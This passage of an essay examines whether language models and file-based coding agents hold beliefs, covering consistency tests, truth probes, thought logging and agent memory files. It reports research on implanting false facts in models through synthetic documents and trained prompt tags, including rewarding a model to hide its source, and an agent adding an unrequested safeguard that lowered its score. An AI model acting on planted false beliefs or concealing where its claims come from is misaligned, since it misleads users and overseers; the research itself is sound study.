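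They also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a proposition p. The model receives the question "Is it the case that p?", and they add up the probabilities of all the ways it might say yes and all the ways it might say no:

credence in p = probability of yes / (probability of yes + probability of no)

If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to various forms of "yes", 0.2 to forms of "no" and 0.2 to replies that avoid the question, its credence is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The definition doesn't guarantee that credences are coherent, so a model could have a credence of 0.6 in both "it is raining" and "it is not raining".

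Hofweber and colleagues use a standard argument to explain why credences of 0.6 in both a proposition and its negation would be a fault in a model that aims at truth. They score each credence by the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. Whichever proposition is true, the two credences of 0.6 score 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, while two credences of 0.5 would score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, so the incoherent pair is further from the truth. The measure of credence relies only on the model's answers, so it would fail for a model that lies.

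### Do the answers stay the same?

In the simplest experiments, researchers ask a model related questions and compare its answers. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) further trained models to check facts and answer questions, then tested them this way. The models had about 100 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The table shows how often they passed each test.

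| Test | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to a reworded question | "Player Ali Kanaan plays for what team?" and "What team is Ali Kanaan associated with?" | 69.5% |
| Same answer with other names for a person and a relation | An award that "Mary Good" received and one that "Mary Lowe Good" won | 25.8% |
| Right about a consequence, given that it was right about the premise | A viper is a vertebrate, so it has a brain | 85.6% |
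| Rejects the premise when it rejects the consequence | If a viper has no brain, it is not a vertebrate | 16.5% |

A model that judged every sentence separately could produce both of the last two results, even though they seem to conflict. If it is usually right, it will usually accept both the premise and the consequence without connecting them. The final test uses only cases where the model gets the consequence wrong, and there it would change its verdict on the premise only if it connected the two sentences.

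Hase and colleagues also changed a model's verdict on each of 10,444 factual claims, one at a time, using ordinary training steps, and recorded which other verdicts changed. Each change altered about 180 others on average. They saw no reason why particular claims were connected, and for one claim in twenty the change made at least 211 correct verdicts wrong. Ramsey and colleagues expected this kind of interference when weights store many facts together. But among questions that a model had at first answered wrongly, correcting the answer raised the consistency of its replies to rewordings from 61.4 to 94.5 percent.

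Newer models do much better, though rewording still affects them. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), GPT-4.1 answered 94.4 percent of the questions in one set correctly in their original wording, and 84.6 percent on a stricter measure that took rewordings into account. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the gap between the two scores. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, scored 80.7 and 52.6 percent without reasoning, and 98.4 and 91.3 percent with it. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared the moral verdicts of five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten pairs of reworded scenarios. Each model gave matching verdicts on at least nine pairs. This suggests that large inconsistencies are now uncommon, but ten pairs are too few to show more than that.

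Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, added an irrelevant sentence before each question without changing the question itself. For example, they put a remark that artists may release an EP in any year of their career before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. They sampled 30 answers with such additions and 30 without, and measured how much the answers shifted. Stable answers were more often correct. The chance that a correct answer had a higher stability score than an incorrect one, where 0.5 means no link, averaged 0.92 over 16 models for arithmetic word problems and 0.82 for short factual questions, but only 0.60 for high-school statistics. On the statistics questions, newer models tended to give more stable answers.

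These experiments measure how stable a model's answer is, and a false answer can be stable. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a stable wrong answer is a sign of a false belief. He compares a model whose answer depends on the prompt to people who are in between believing and not believing something.

People are inconsistent too, so it would be unfair to deny that models have beliefs because of a few contradictions. Hase and colleagues say that strict definitions of belief exclude many beliefs that real people hold, and Herrmann and Levinstein require only enough coherence for talk of belief to be useful. This is a good reply to anyone who demands perfect consistency, but it doesn't excuse every inconsistency. We would not say that someone has a belief about Mary Good's awards if they usually gave a different answer when asked about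 her by a fuller name.

Hofweber and colleagues describe a complication with no close parallel in people. The world contains no contradictions, but a model's training text contains many, so a model that contradicts itself may be irrational or may simply have learned its text well. To tell which, they and others trained a new model on partly artificial text in which they controlled the amount of contradiction. The model's probabilities largely tracked that amount, which they take as some evidence that rational norms affect the model. But when the researchers updated its beliefs, the results fell far short of probability theory's ideal.

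A model could give perfectly consistent answers by using something like Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase book, since a large enough phrase book contains every rewording of a question. Researchers have to look inside the model to rule this out.

### Reading truth from activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of a text from some of a network's activations rather than from the text itself. To predict whether a statement is true, the most common design multiplies each activation by a separate learned weight, adds the products and converts the sum into a probability. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction if the probe predicts truth accurately.

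Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were more than 80 percent accurate on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". Their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, about chance level, even after the probes had trained on some other negated sentences. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original data but was not truth itself.

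Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of a 32-layer Llama model. They trained the probes on affirmative statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements. But from layer 4 to layer 10, they almost always rated true negated statements as false and false ones as true. In the middle layers, the same method worked on both kinds. A probe that detected only whether the city and the country belong together would show the same pattern as in layers 4 to 10, which suggests that the model hasn't yet taken account of "not" there.

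*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that probes' failures on negated statements depend more on the language model than on the probe, and planned tests on models of increasing ability. It counted a probe as successful if it did better than chance on negated statements, which is a weak standard for showing that a probe detects a model's beliefs.

The middle layers don't contain one marker of truth that works for all statements. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth of equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" becomes readable only in later layers, and that probes transfer poorly to tasks that need several steps of calculation. Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the truth directions, and could make the probes transfer better between factual tasks. So what a probe reads as truth may partly result from asking the model to judge the statement.

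A probe may also succeed because of wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this by comparing probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023 with a classifier trained only on the words of the statements. Marks and Tegmark had trained their probes on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. On statements about translations between Spanish and English, the probes reached an accuracy of 0.97, while the wording classifier reached 0.49, about chance. Wording cannot explain this transfer from numbers to translations, so the result is good evidence that something in the activations correlates with truth across subjects. But probes trained only on "larger than" statements did badly on "smaller than" statements, with accuracies of 0.07 for a model with 13 billion weights and 0.55 for one with 70 billion.

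Even a probe that generalised perfectly would show only that the information is there. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes separated every true negated statement from every false one in two models that had learned only from text. One model made only weak use of this distinction in its answers, and the other tended to accept the false statements and reject the true ones. The distinction did not guide what the models said, so at that stage it failed the requirement of use. Further training changed the answers to the negated statements but hardly affected those about diverse facts, perhaps because only the negated statements require the model to combine a fact with "not".

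To show that a model uses the information in its activations, researchers have to change the activations. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play Othello, then built probes that detected the state of the board from its activations, for example whether a black tile was on square e4. When they altered the activations so that the probe indicated a white tile instead, the network made moves suited to a white tile. Marks and Tegmark made a similar change along their truth direction and tested how it affected a model's judgments of whether statements were true.

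The Othello result is more convincing because the rules of the game determine which moves are legal on a given board. A belief about umbrellas or Paris, by contrast, can affect almost anything a model writes. A truth direction that affects answers to "true or false?" plays a part in one task, but Stich required a belief to be used much more widely.

### Implanting a false fact

Researchers can test for wide use by giving a model a new belief and seeing where its effects appear. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as a golfer having turned down a new league. Others contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The researchers compared three methods:

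- **Prompting.** The model received instructions written to convince it of the fact.
- **Weight editing.** They used AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights directly, as described earlier.
- **Training on synthetic documents.** Another model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other texts that took the fact for granted, and the researchers trained the model on these along with the same number of ordinary web pages.

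One of the false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether models would apply it in other tasks, the researchers asked them for smart-oven code, safety rules for a commercial kitchen and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Models that had learned a false fact from a prompt or from documents mostly used it in such tasks, though less so when it was absurd. The edited models mostly did not.

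The researchers then challenged the beliefs by telling the model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from first principles, or by having a second model argue against the claim over four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claim, while the document-trained models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Letting the models reason longer made almost no difference. Beliefs in the most implausible facts were weaker. A model that applied the inverse cube law in physics problems could still identify it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text.

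After either prompting or document training, a truth probe trained on ordinary general knowledge generally classified the implanted claims as true and the real facts as false, except for the most absurd claims. But the prompted models still abandoned the claims in debate, so a probe result of "true" cannot by itself show that a model has a settled belief.

A stricter test used a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true implanted facts. The researchers searched for any direction that could tell implanted falsehoods from truths, including on subjects that the probe hadn't seen. They found one for most false facts, but not for the most plausible ones that the model had learned from documents, including all the invented events from after its training data ended. The probe's success doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the other false facts, because synthetic documents use more words expressing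 surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that.

Slocum and colleagues also found that more varied documents implanted facts more deeply. With the number of documents held fixed, greater variety barely affected the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the fact in other tasks. This supports the suggestion that weight editing has narrow effects because it inserts a bare association. Whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none made no clear difference. A careful believer would give these sources different weight, so this kind of training produces states that guide behaviour widely but respond poorly to the quality of evidence.

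Training can make a language model act on statements in its prompt as if it already knew them. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to do this for any statement inside a tag marked "facts". The training used documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in the tag before each document. They then tested the model on statements it had not seen in training, and counted a response only if it acted on the statement without mentioning the tag or the prompt. On simple questions, the share of responses that counted rose from 9 percent for the original model to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after 10,000.

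Training a model to treat the text inside a tag as true comes close to a working version of Fodor's belief box. The same words elsewhere in the prompt may be a request or a story. The resulting belief was weaker than one implanted by training on documents about that particular fact, especially when a user pushed back. The method also worked less well for facts dated after the model's training data ended, because the model tended to attribute them to the prompt.

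Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean "behaves as if it believes", which is the instrumental sense. To look for evidence beyond behaviour, they translated activations from the middle layers into the words those activations most favoured, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". These words came up often when the original model processed a false statement from the tag, but in the trained model they were about as rare for false statements as for true ones. In a further stage, they rewarded the model for never naming the tag as its source. They warn that this makes the belief rate harder to trust, because a model can learn to pass the test without acquiring the belief.

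### A log of a system's beliefs and goals

Each of these probes looks for a proposition the researcher chose beforehand. Smith's clause (a) makes a more ambitious claim, that observers will find an account of what the whole process knows. Chalmers describes a research programme, propositional interpretability, that would test this by explaining a system through its attitudes to propositions, such as beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence. Its main challenge is thought logging, which means building a second system that takes the details of an AI system's computation and lists the AI system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, an 80 percent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

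Chalmers explains why knowing which concepts a system represents is not enough to identify its beliefs. A system whose activations contain the concepts "kill" and "humans" could be representing an order to kill humans or an order not to. An observer also has to know the system's attitude, such as belief or desire, because a system that believes a war has begun is very different from one that wants a war.

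David Lewis posed an earlier version of this problem when he imagined knowing every physical fact about a man named Karl and having to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings. McCarthy's criteria for ascribing beliefs to machines were another attempt at this kind of problem. Researchers actually have nearly all the computational facts about an AI system, but they don't have a complete theory of what gives an internal state its meaning. Chalmers thinks such a theory will probably combine what normally causes the state with how the system uses it, which roughly correspond to what a probe detects and what an intervention shows.

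He finds a different obstacle in each current method:

- **Causal tracing** handles one chosen fact at a time, and its results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.
- **Probes** need examples whose truth the researchers already know, and a standard probe covers only one proposition. Feng and colleagues have built probes that find a name and a country separately and then detect whether the model has joined them, as in "Greg lives in Italy", but only for small artificial worlds.
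- **Sparse autoencoders** are networks that re-encode activations as a few active features out of a very large number. They can find features nobody had listed in advance, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge in a Claude model, but these are mostly concepts and not propositions.
- **Written reasoning** already consists of sentences, but it can leave out or misstate what produced the answer.

None of these methods yet provides a general way to record both goals and beliefs. No log could list every belief, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time or that matter most. The log may also need facts about the system's surroundings, since the same computation could be about a bridge in one place and a conveyor in another.

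Some critics object that AI systems have no minds and therefore no beliefs to log. Chalmers proposes generalised attitudes that don't require a mind, so that even a thermostat can represent the temperature and have a target. Engineers can log these attitudes without first settling whether the system has a mind, but a successful log would not by itself show that the system believes anything in the ordinary sense.

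An accurate log of a system's attitudes wouldn't prove that Smith was right. Chalmers says that propositional interpretability doesn't require a language of thought, and a log could list accurate sentences even if no separate part of the network corresponded to any of them, as with McCarthy's list of a thermostat's beliefs. Smith's hypothesis requires the system to contain readable parts that cause its behaviour. Chalmers also mentions mechanism logging, an extended version that would record the mechanism responsible for each attitude. To test Smith's hypothesis, researchers would then have to alter that mechanism and check whether the system's behaviour changed as the logged sentence would lead them to expect.

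## Agents that keep their knowledge in text files

A language model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop and gives it tools, such as a command line, and often files that it can read and write. The model can use only its weights and its context, the text it receives as input. Each session starts with a fresh context, so an agent can use what it found out last week only if that was saved in a file or the model has since been trained on it. Most of these files contain ordinary English sentences. A system built around a neural network can therefore store sentences, even though nobody can read any in the network's weights.

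### The memory stream

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, a simulated town called Smallville with 25 characters, each run by a version of ChatGPT. Every character has a memory stream, a list of dated English sentences. As a character moves around the town, the program adds sentences about what the character observes, such as an empty refrigerator. The stream soon grows too long for the model's context, so before each decision the program picks the memories that score highest for the current situation. The model reads them and writes what the character does next.

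The model also writes plans and general conclusions, and the program adds these to the stream. Without plans, a character called Klaus would have lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one. To reach conclusions, the program prompts the model for questions that could be answered from the last hundred memories, retrieves memories for each question, and prompts the model for insights that cite their evidence. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research, and the model listed the numbers of the memories that supported it. These citations resemble the reasons in Doyle's truth maintenance system. But the stream only grows, so a conclusion stays in it even if the memories behind it turn out to be wrong.

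A hundred people ranked interview answers from the full version of the characters and from versions that lacked some or all of these kinds of memory. The full version's answers were the most believable, and answers became less believable with each kind of memory removed. This is good evidence that the stored sentences affect what the characters say. It doesn't show that the characters believe the sentences, because people judged only how convincing the answers were. Park and colleagues describe their talk of agents doing things as shorthand that does not imply genuine agency.

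### Choosing among three memories

The score that decides which memories the model sees has three parts:

- **Recency** is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory.
- **Importance** is a whole number from 1 to 10. The model assigns it when the memory is new, on a scale that runs from brushing one's teeth to a break-up.
- **Relevance** is the similarity between the memory and the current situation. The model turns each text into a vector, and the program takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way.

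The program rescales each part so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then multiplies each part by a weight and adds the results. Park and colleagues set all the weights to 1, and *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scheme.

Suppose a courier in such a town has three memories and must choose a road to the hospital. The values below are invented. Each cell gives the original value, then the rescaled one.

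| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is closed | 100 | 0.61 → 0 | 6 → 0.63 | 0.8 → 1 | 1.63 |
| I had porridge for breakfast | 2 | 0.99 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0.2 → 0 | 1.00 |
| My sister is getting married | 30 | 0.86 → 0.66 | 9 → 1 | 0.3 → 0.17 | 1.83 |

For instance, the wedding's recency of 0.86 becomes (0.86 − 0.61) / (0.99 − 0.61) = 0.66. The wedding ranks first, so if the context had room for only one memory, the courier would choose a road without knowing about the bridge. A real context has room for many memories, but a real stream also has many more to choose from. Doubling the weight on relevance would put the bridge first, by 2.63 to 2.00. So a true sentence that the courier needs can be in memory and still have no effect because of how the programmer set the weights.

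The characters in Smallville made mistakes like this. Rajiv had heard that Sam was running for mayor, but when asked about the election he answered that he hadn't been following it closely. Tom retrieved the memory that he was going to discuss the election with Isabella at her Valentine's Day party, but not the memory of hearing about the party, so he wasn't sure there was one.

### The files of current coding agents

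In Smallville, the surrounding program stores the memories and chooses which ones the model sees. Current coding agents, which write and test software, leave more of this to the model. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* describes their memory files as an example of the principle that an agent manages its own memory. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, part of the 2026 documentation for its agent Claude Code, describes two kinds of files. People write CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions and facts about a project, and Claude Code loads it in full at the start of every session. Claude writes the other notes itself, for example about how it fixed a bug, and keeps an index of them in MEMORY.md. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first, and Claude opens the detailed notes only when it needs them. No formula scores the notes, so the model has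 to judge which ones matter.

OpenAI's agent Codex similarly reads instructions from files. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex joins the instruction files it finds from a project's top folder down to the current one, and stops adding files once they total 32 kilobytes. Files that come later in the prompt override earlier ones. OpenAI's *Memories* describes an optional feature that turns earlier conversations into memory files in the background. OpenAI calls these files "a helpful local recall layer" and tells users to store elsewhere any rules that must always apply.

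Anthropic is equally cautious, describing both sorts of file as "context, not enforced configuration" and warning that Claude may choose arbitrarily between two contradictory rules. For actions that must happen every time, it recommends a hook, which is a command that Claude Code runs at a fixed point whatever the model decides. This is a practical version of the old division between statements and procedures, with facts and advice in the file and actions that must always happen in program code.

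### English as a language of thought

Two philosophers have used the Smallville characters to argue that some AI systems already have beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, ask whether things can go well or badly for an AI system, which on some theories depends on what it desires. They apply Fodor's three conditions for beliefs and desires to the memory stream:

1. The sentences in the stream can be true or false, so they are semantically evaluable.
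2. The presence of a sentence in the stream helps to cause what the character does.
3. People can explain and predict the character's behaviour from its beliefs and desires, as they do with one another.

They conclude that such agents satisfy the language of thought hypothesis, and that "their language of thought is English". A character believes something if its stream contains a declarative sentence stating it, and desires something if the stream contains a sentence beginning "You desire that". Fodor's "belief box" referred to the role a sentence plays, not to a place where it is stored, and in these agents the program and the model together give sentences that role.

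Their main example is Isabella, whose initial description contained the goal of holding the party. She invited people, decorated the café and asked a friend to help, all of which would be hard to explain without mentioning the goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini overstate the case when they write that she met every resident of the town. Park and colleagues found that twelve other characters had heard about the party by the end, and five of them came. Of the seven who stayed away, three cited other commitments, and the other four said they were interested but made no plan to go. People do that too, but it means the third condition holds only roughly for these characters.

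The first condition also needs care, because English words in a file don't necessarily have their English meanings. If a programmer stored the opposite of every note and reversed it whenever the model read it, the file would contain "the bridge is open" while the courier took the ring road to avoid a closed bridge. The plain reading works in Smallville only because the rest of the program uses the sentences with their ordinary English meanings.

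A more serious difficulty is that Fodor's theory also covers thinking, which he took to be a causal sequence of inner sentences. A character's stored memories are sentences, and so is the plan that the model writes. But the model gets from the memories to the plan by computing with activations, and nobody has shown that these form sentences in English or any other language. Although the character's program clearly keeps its records in English, it is unclear whether the character also thinks in English. Current models that reason in writing before they act come closer to Fodor's picture because they write some of the intermediate steps as sentences. But written reasoning can leave out or misstate what produced an answer, as Chalmers pointed out.

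Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the agents have beliefs on Fodor's theory and on most theories that define belief by dispositions or by how well attributing it explains behaviour, since these require little of a system's internal structure. They allow that agents without conscious experience might be borderline believers if belief partly requires such experience, as Schwitzgebel holds. They also allow that a theory defining belief by the detailed workings of human psychology might exclude the agents altogether. Their argument is therefore strongest in conditional form, since someone who accepts Fodor's three conditions as sufficient has little reason to deny that the agents meet them.

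### Smith's clauses applied to a file

A file of notes only partly satisfies clause (a) of Smith's hypothesis. Anyone can read "The API tests require a local Redis instance", an example from Anthropic's documentation, as a statement about a project whose tests need a database program called Redis. But the clause requires an account of the knowledge that the whole process exhibits, and some of that knowledge is not in the file. A Smallville character called Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as an economist who had written *Wealth of Nations*. That information was not in her memory stream. It came from the model's weights, which contain facts about the eighteenth-century economist of the same name.

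Clause (b) holds only some of the time. A note has no effect while it sits in a file that the agent never opens, or below line 200 of the index. Anthropic mentions an even clearer case, the comments that people leave for one another in CLAUDE.md between special markers, which Claude Code removes before it passes the text to the model. People can read these comments, but like comments in program code they have no effect, unless Claude opens the file itself. Even a note that does reach the context plays the "essential role" Smith had in mind only if the agent would have behaved differently without it.

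The word "formal" in clause (b) is also hard to apply to these agents. The colour program in Prolog works the same if someone replaces "snow" with "q17" throughout, because its rules only check whether symbols match. If someone replaced "bridge" with "q17" throughout a courier agent's notes and instructions, the agent could still apply a note that no vehicle can cross a closed q17. But it could no longer use what it had learned in training about bridges, such as that a closed one may be dangerous or that there is probably a river below it. The model computes on symbols without any outside interpreter, so it is still formal in a broad sense. But the effect of a note depends on associations stored across billions of weights, and no engineer can list those as rules.

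### Otto's notebook

In one respect, an agent resembles a person with no long-term memory who keeps careful notes. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, described such a person to argue that beliefs can lie partly outside the head. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She believed this before she recalled it. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address and walks there. According to Clark and Chalmers, Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, because the notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for Inga. They add a Twin Otto, physically identical to Otto from the skin in, who wrote down 51st Street by mistake. He believes that the museum is on 51st Street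 and goes there.

One objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers answer that this adds "one step too many" to the explanation, as would saying that Inga goes to 53rd Street because of her beliefs about her own memory. To the objection that someone could take the notebook away, they reply that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain. Others object that Otto has to perceive his notes, whereas Inga just remembers. They reply that if Otto and the notebook form one system, reading it is a flow of information inside that system.

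Later critics argue that ink on paper, unlike a thought, has meaning only because people read it. They also argue that human memory has regularities a notebook lacks, such as old memories interfering with new ones, so psychologists gain little by treating the two as one kind of thing. This second objection is persuasive about the science of memory, but it doesn't settle whether Otto believes, in the ordinary sense, what is written in his notebook.

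Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's a clear case, and an agent's file has them to different degrees.

- **He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.** CLAUDE.md meets this easily, since the model receives it every session. The detailed notes meet it only if the model decides to open them.
- **The information is easy to get.** This is true of any text in the context. A small model can still make hard work of it, as Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, noticed when GPT-5.1 mini spent several commands looking for instruction files that it already had in its context.
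- **He automatically endorses what he finds.** Agents often do this, but not reliably, and some of the evidence below concerns how often they fail to.
- **He consciously endorsed the information in the past, which is why it is there.** This fits the notes an agent writes itself, if we ignore the word "consciously". It doesn't fit instructions that a developer wrote.

The fourth feature matters less than it seems, because Clark and Chalmers doubt that belief requires it. They leave open whether Otto would believe information that someone else had slipped into his notebook.

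The objection that Otto only has beliefs about his notebook applies more strongly to agents than to Otto. Claude Code passes the contents of CLAUDE.md to the model as a user message, so the model receives its standing notes in the same way as a request someone has just typed. Before further training, the model that Sutradhar and Roger studied seldom acted on a false statement in its prompt without mentioning the source, which looks more like a reader reporting a document than like Inga remembering an address. After training, it usually acted on such statements without comment, so the difference between reporting and remembering is a matter of degree, and developers can change it.

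### Notes that agents follow, ignore or fail to correct

Coding agents act on what they find in their files. Gloaguen and colleagues tested four combinations of agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 software projects, with no instruction file, with one written by the project's developers, and with one generated by the agent itself. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Part of that gap may be because projects whose files mention uv also depend on it. But agents also used such tools more with a file than without one, which is evidence that the files affect what agents do.

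The files hardly changed how well the agents did their tasks. Developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percent on average, which could easily be chance, and both sorts of file made the agents take more steps and cost more to run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sensibly concludes that a file can make an agent run a command or avoid a folder without changing the final score. Task success is therefore a poor test of clause (b). Gloaguen and colleagues also suggest that the models may have learned so much about Python in training that the notes add little. In that case, the file and the weights hold the same information, and removing it from either one alone would change nothing.

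Agents sometimes fail to use a note that is already in their context. In one set of hard tests in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the memory system put the correct, latest value in the context in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Better retrieval barely improved this. Agents that had a complete transcript of earlier events, with nothing to retrieve, still ignored up to half of the facts in episodes that needed several at once. So the worked example above shows only one of the ways a stored sentence can fail to affect what an agent does.

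The opposite fault is relying on a note that is no longer true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which later information makes an earlier memory outdated. If a user who used to live in Leeds mentions a new flat in Lisbon, for example, the model should notice that the old address is out of date, should not go along with a question that assumes the user is still in Leeds, and should suggest a market in Lisbon when the user wants to go shopping. The best model tested got 55.2 percent of the questions right. Models often found the update without acting on it, and they had trouble recognising that one change made related memories out of date. The paper was published in May 2026, and newer models may well do better, but it is still the most direct evidence that agents' notes fall short on revision, one of the conditions on use for belief.

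Instruction files go out of date in the same way. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) gives the example of pyflow, a program for analysing code, whose AGENTS.md file contains an outdated command for running some of its tests. When researchers write an instruction that contradicts the code it describes, agents follow the instruction. A careful programmer would trust the code, because that is what runs. Like Otto, the agents in these tests endorse their notes automatically, but they do so even when they can see better evidence.

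*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) recommends adding a sentence to the instruction file that tells the agent to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation, and to point out each inconsistency. With this sentence in the file, both agents in the study reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs.

Different agents can also interpret the same file differently. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four agents the same 278-word file, which contained two rules that conflicted on his tasks. One told them to add a safeguard against repeated requests, and the other told them to do exactly what the task asked. Three agents did what the task asked. The fourth, Codex, added the safeguard, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent because the tests checked for what the task asked. Dhuri ran each combination only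 once, and the agents used different models, so the experiment is weak evidence about which agent is better. But it does show that the effect of a sentence in a file depends on which network reads it. In a logic program, the inference rules would determine the outcome, and an engineer could work it out beforehand.

Slocum and colleagues compared prompting with training on documents. Their results suggest that when a note contradicts what a model learned in training, whether the model follows the note depends on how implausible it is and how hard someone challenges it. A note in a file is therefore easier to add than a fact learned in training, but the model also abandons it more easily.

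### Changing one sentence

An engineer can edit a text file to run the experiment that nobody could run on Network A. For example, the engineer could change "Redis" to "PostgreSQL", another database program, in the note that the tests require Redis, and then give the agent the same tasks as before. Each version needs several runs because a model's answers vary. As a direct effect, the agent would start PostgreSQL before running the tests. A narrow rule could also produce that behavior, so tasks in which the note matters but the request doesn't mention it are more informative. The table lists this change and some useful comparisons.

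| Change | What one would expect if the agent believes the note |
|---|---|
| Replace "Redis" with "PostgreSQL" | The agent starts PostgreSQL, names it in a guide for new colleagues, and suspects it first when the tests cannot connect |
| Reword the note without changing its meaning | The same behaviour as before |
| Move the note into a list of abandoned ideas | The agent stops relying on it |
| Delete the note | The agent looks in the code, asks, or guesses from what it learned in training |
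| Keep the note, but make the project's settings name another database | The agent notices the conflict, checks, and corrects the note |

This experiment is a laboratory version of Twin Otto. The two agents have identical weights and differ only in one file entry, so any systematic difference in behaviour comes from that entry. The experiment is also much cleaner than editing weights, since the other sentences in the file stay unchanged. Existing results bear on several rows of the table. The use of uv suggests that direct effects are strong. Cohen and colleagues' comparison suggests that consequences follow more readily from a sentence in the prompt than from an edit to the weights, though the results on outdated memories show that agents still miss many of them. Agents do badly on the last row unless someone has told them how to treat such conflicts.

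*Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies a related idea to choosing memories. The method estimates whether including a memory in the context improves the answer, rather than selecting memories that resemble the question, and leaves out those that have no effect or make the answer worse. It doesn't check whether a memory's effect matches what its sentence means, which the changes in the table are meant to test.

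Passing the test in every row would show that the note functions as a belief in that agent. A critic such as Searle could still deny that the agent understands what a database is, and changing the sentence in the note cannot refute that objection.

### Advice without logic

McCarthy wanted people to be able to improve a program by telling it things, without knowing much about how it worked or what it already knew. Coding agents now allow this. A user can ask Claude to remember to use one software installer instead of another, and Anthropic says Claude will save the request in its notes for later sessions. The user doesn't need to write in a formal language or know what is already in the notes.

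Some of the Advice Taker's problems are easier for these agents. Unlike the Advice Taker, an agent that reads "the car has no fuel" can drop its plan without anyone rewriting a rule about driving. The sentence about trusting the code over the documentation is close to what McCarthy meant by writing heuristics as sentences, since it tells the agent how to use its other sentences.

Agents that keep their knowledge in text files lack the guarantee that logic provided. Anyone can check by hand that McCarthy's sixteen premises lead to the order to walk to the car, and a correct theorem prover with those premises cannot ignore one. An agent ignored the right value in 25 of 55 episodes, and nobody could have predicted which ones. These agents also only partly answer Bar-Hillel's question of how a machine finds the relevant facts among millions. Claude Code loads a 200-line index, and the model chooses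 which other notes to open.
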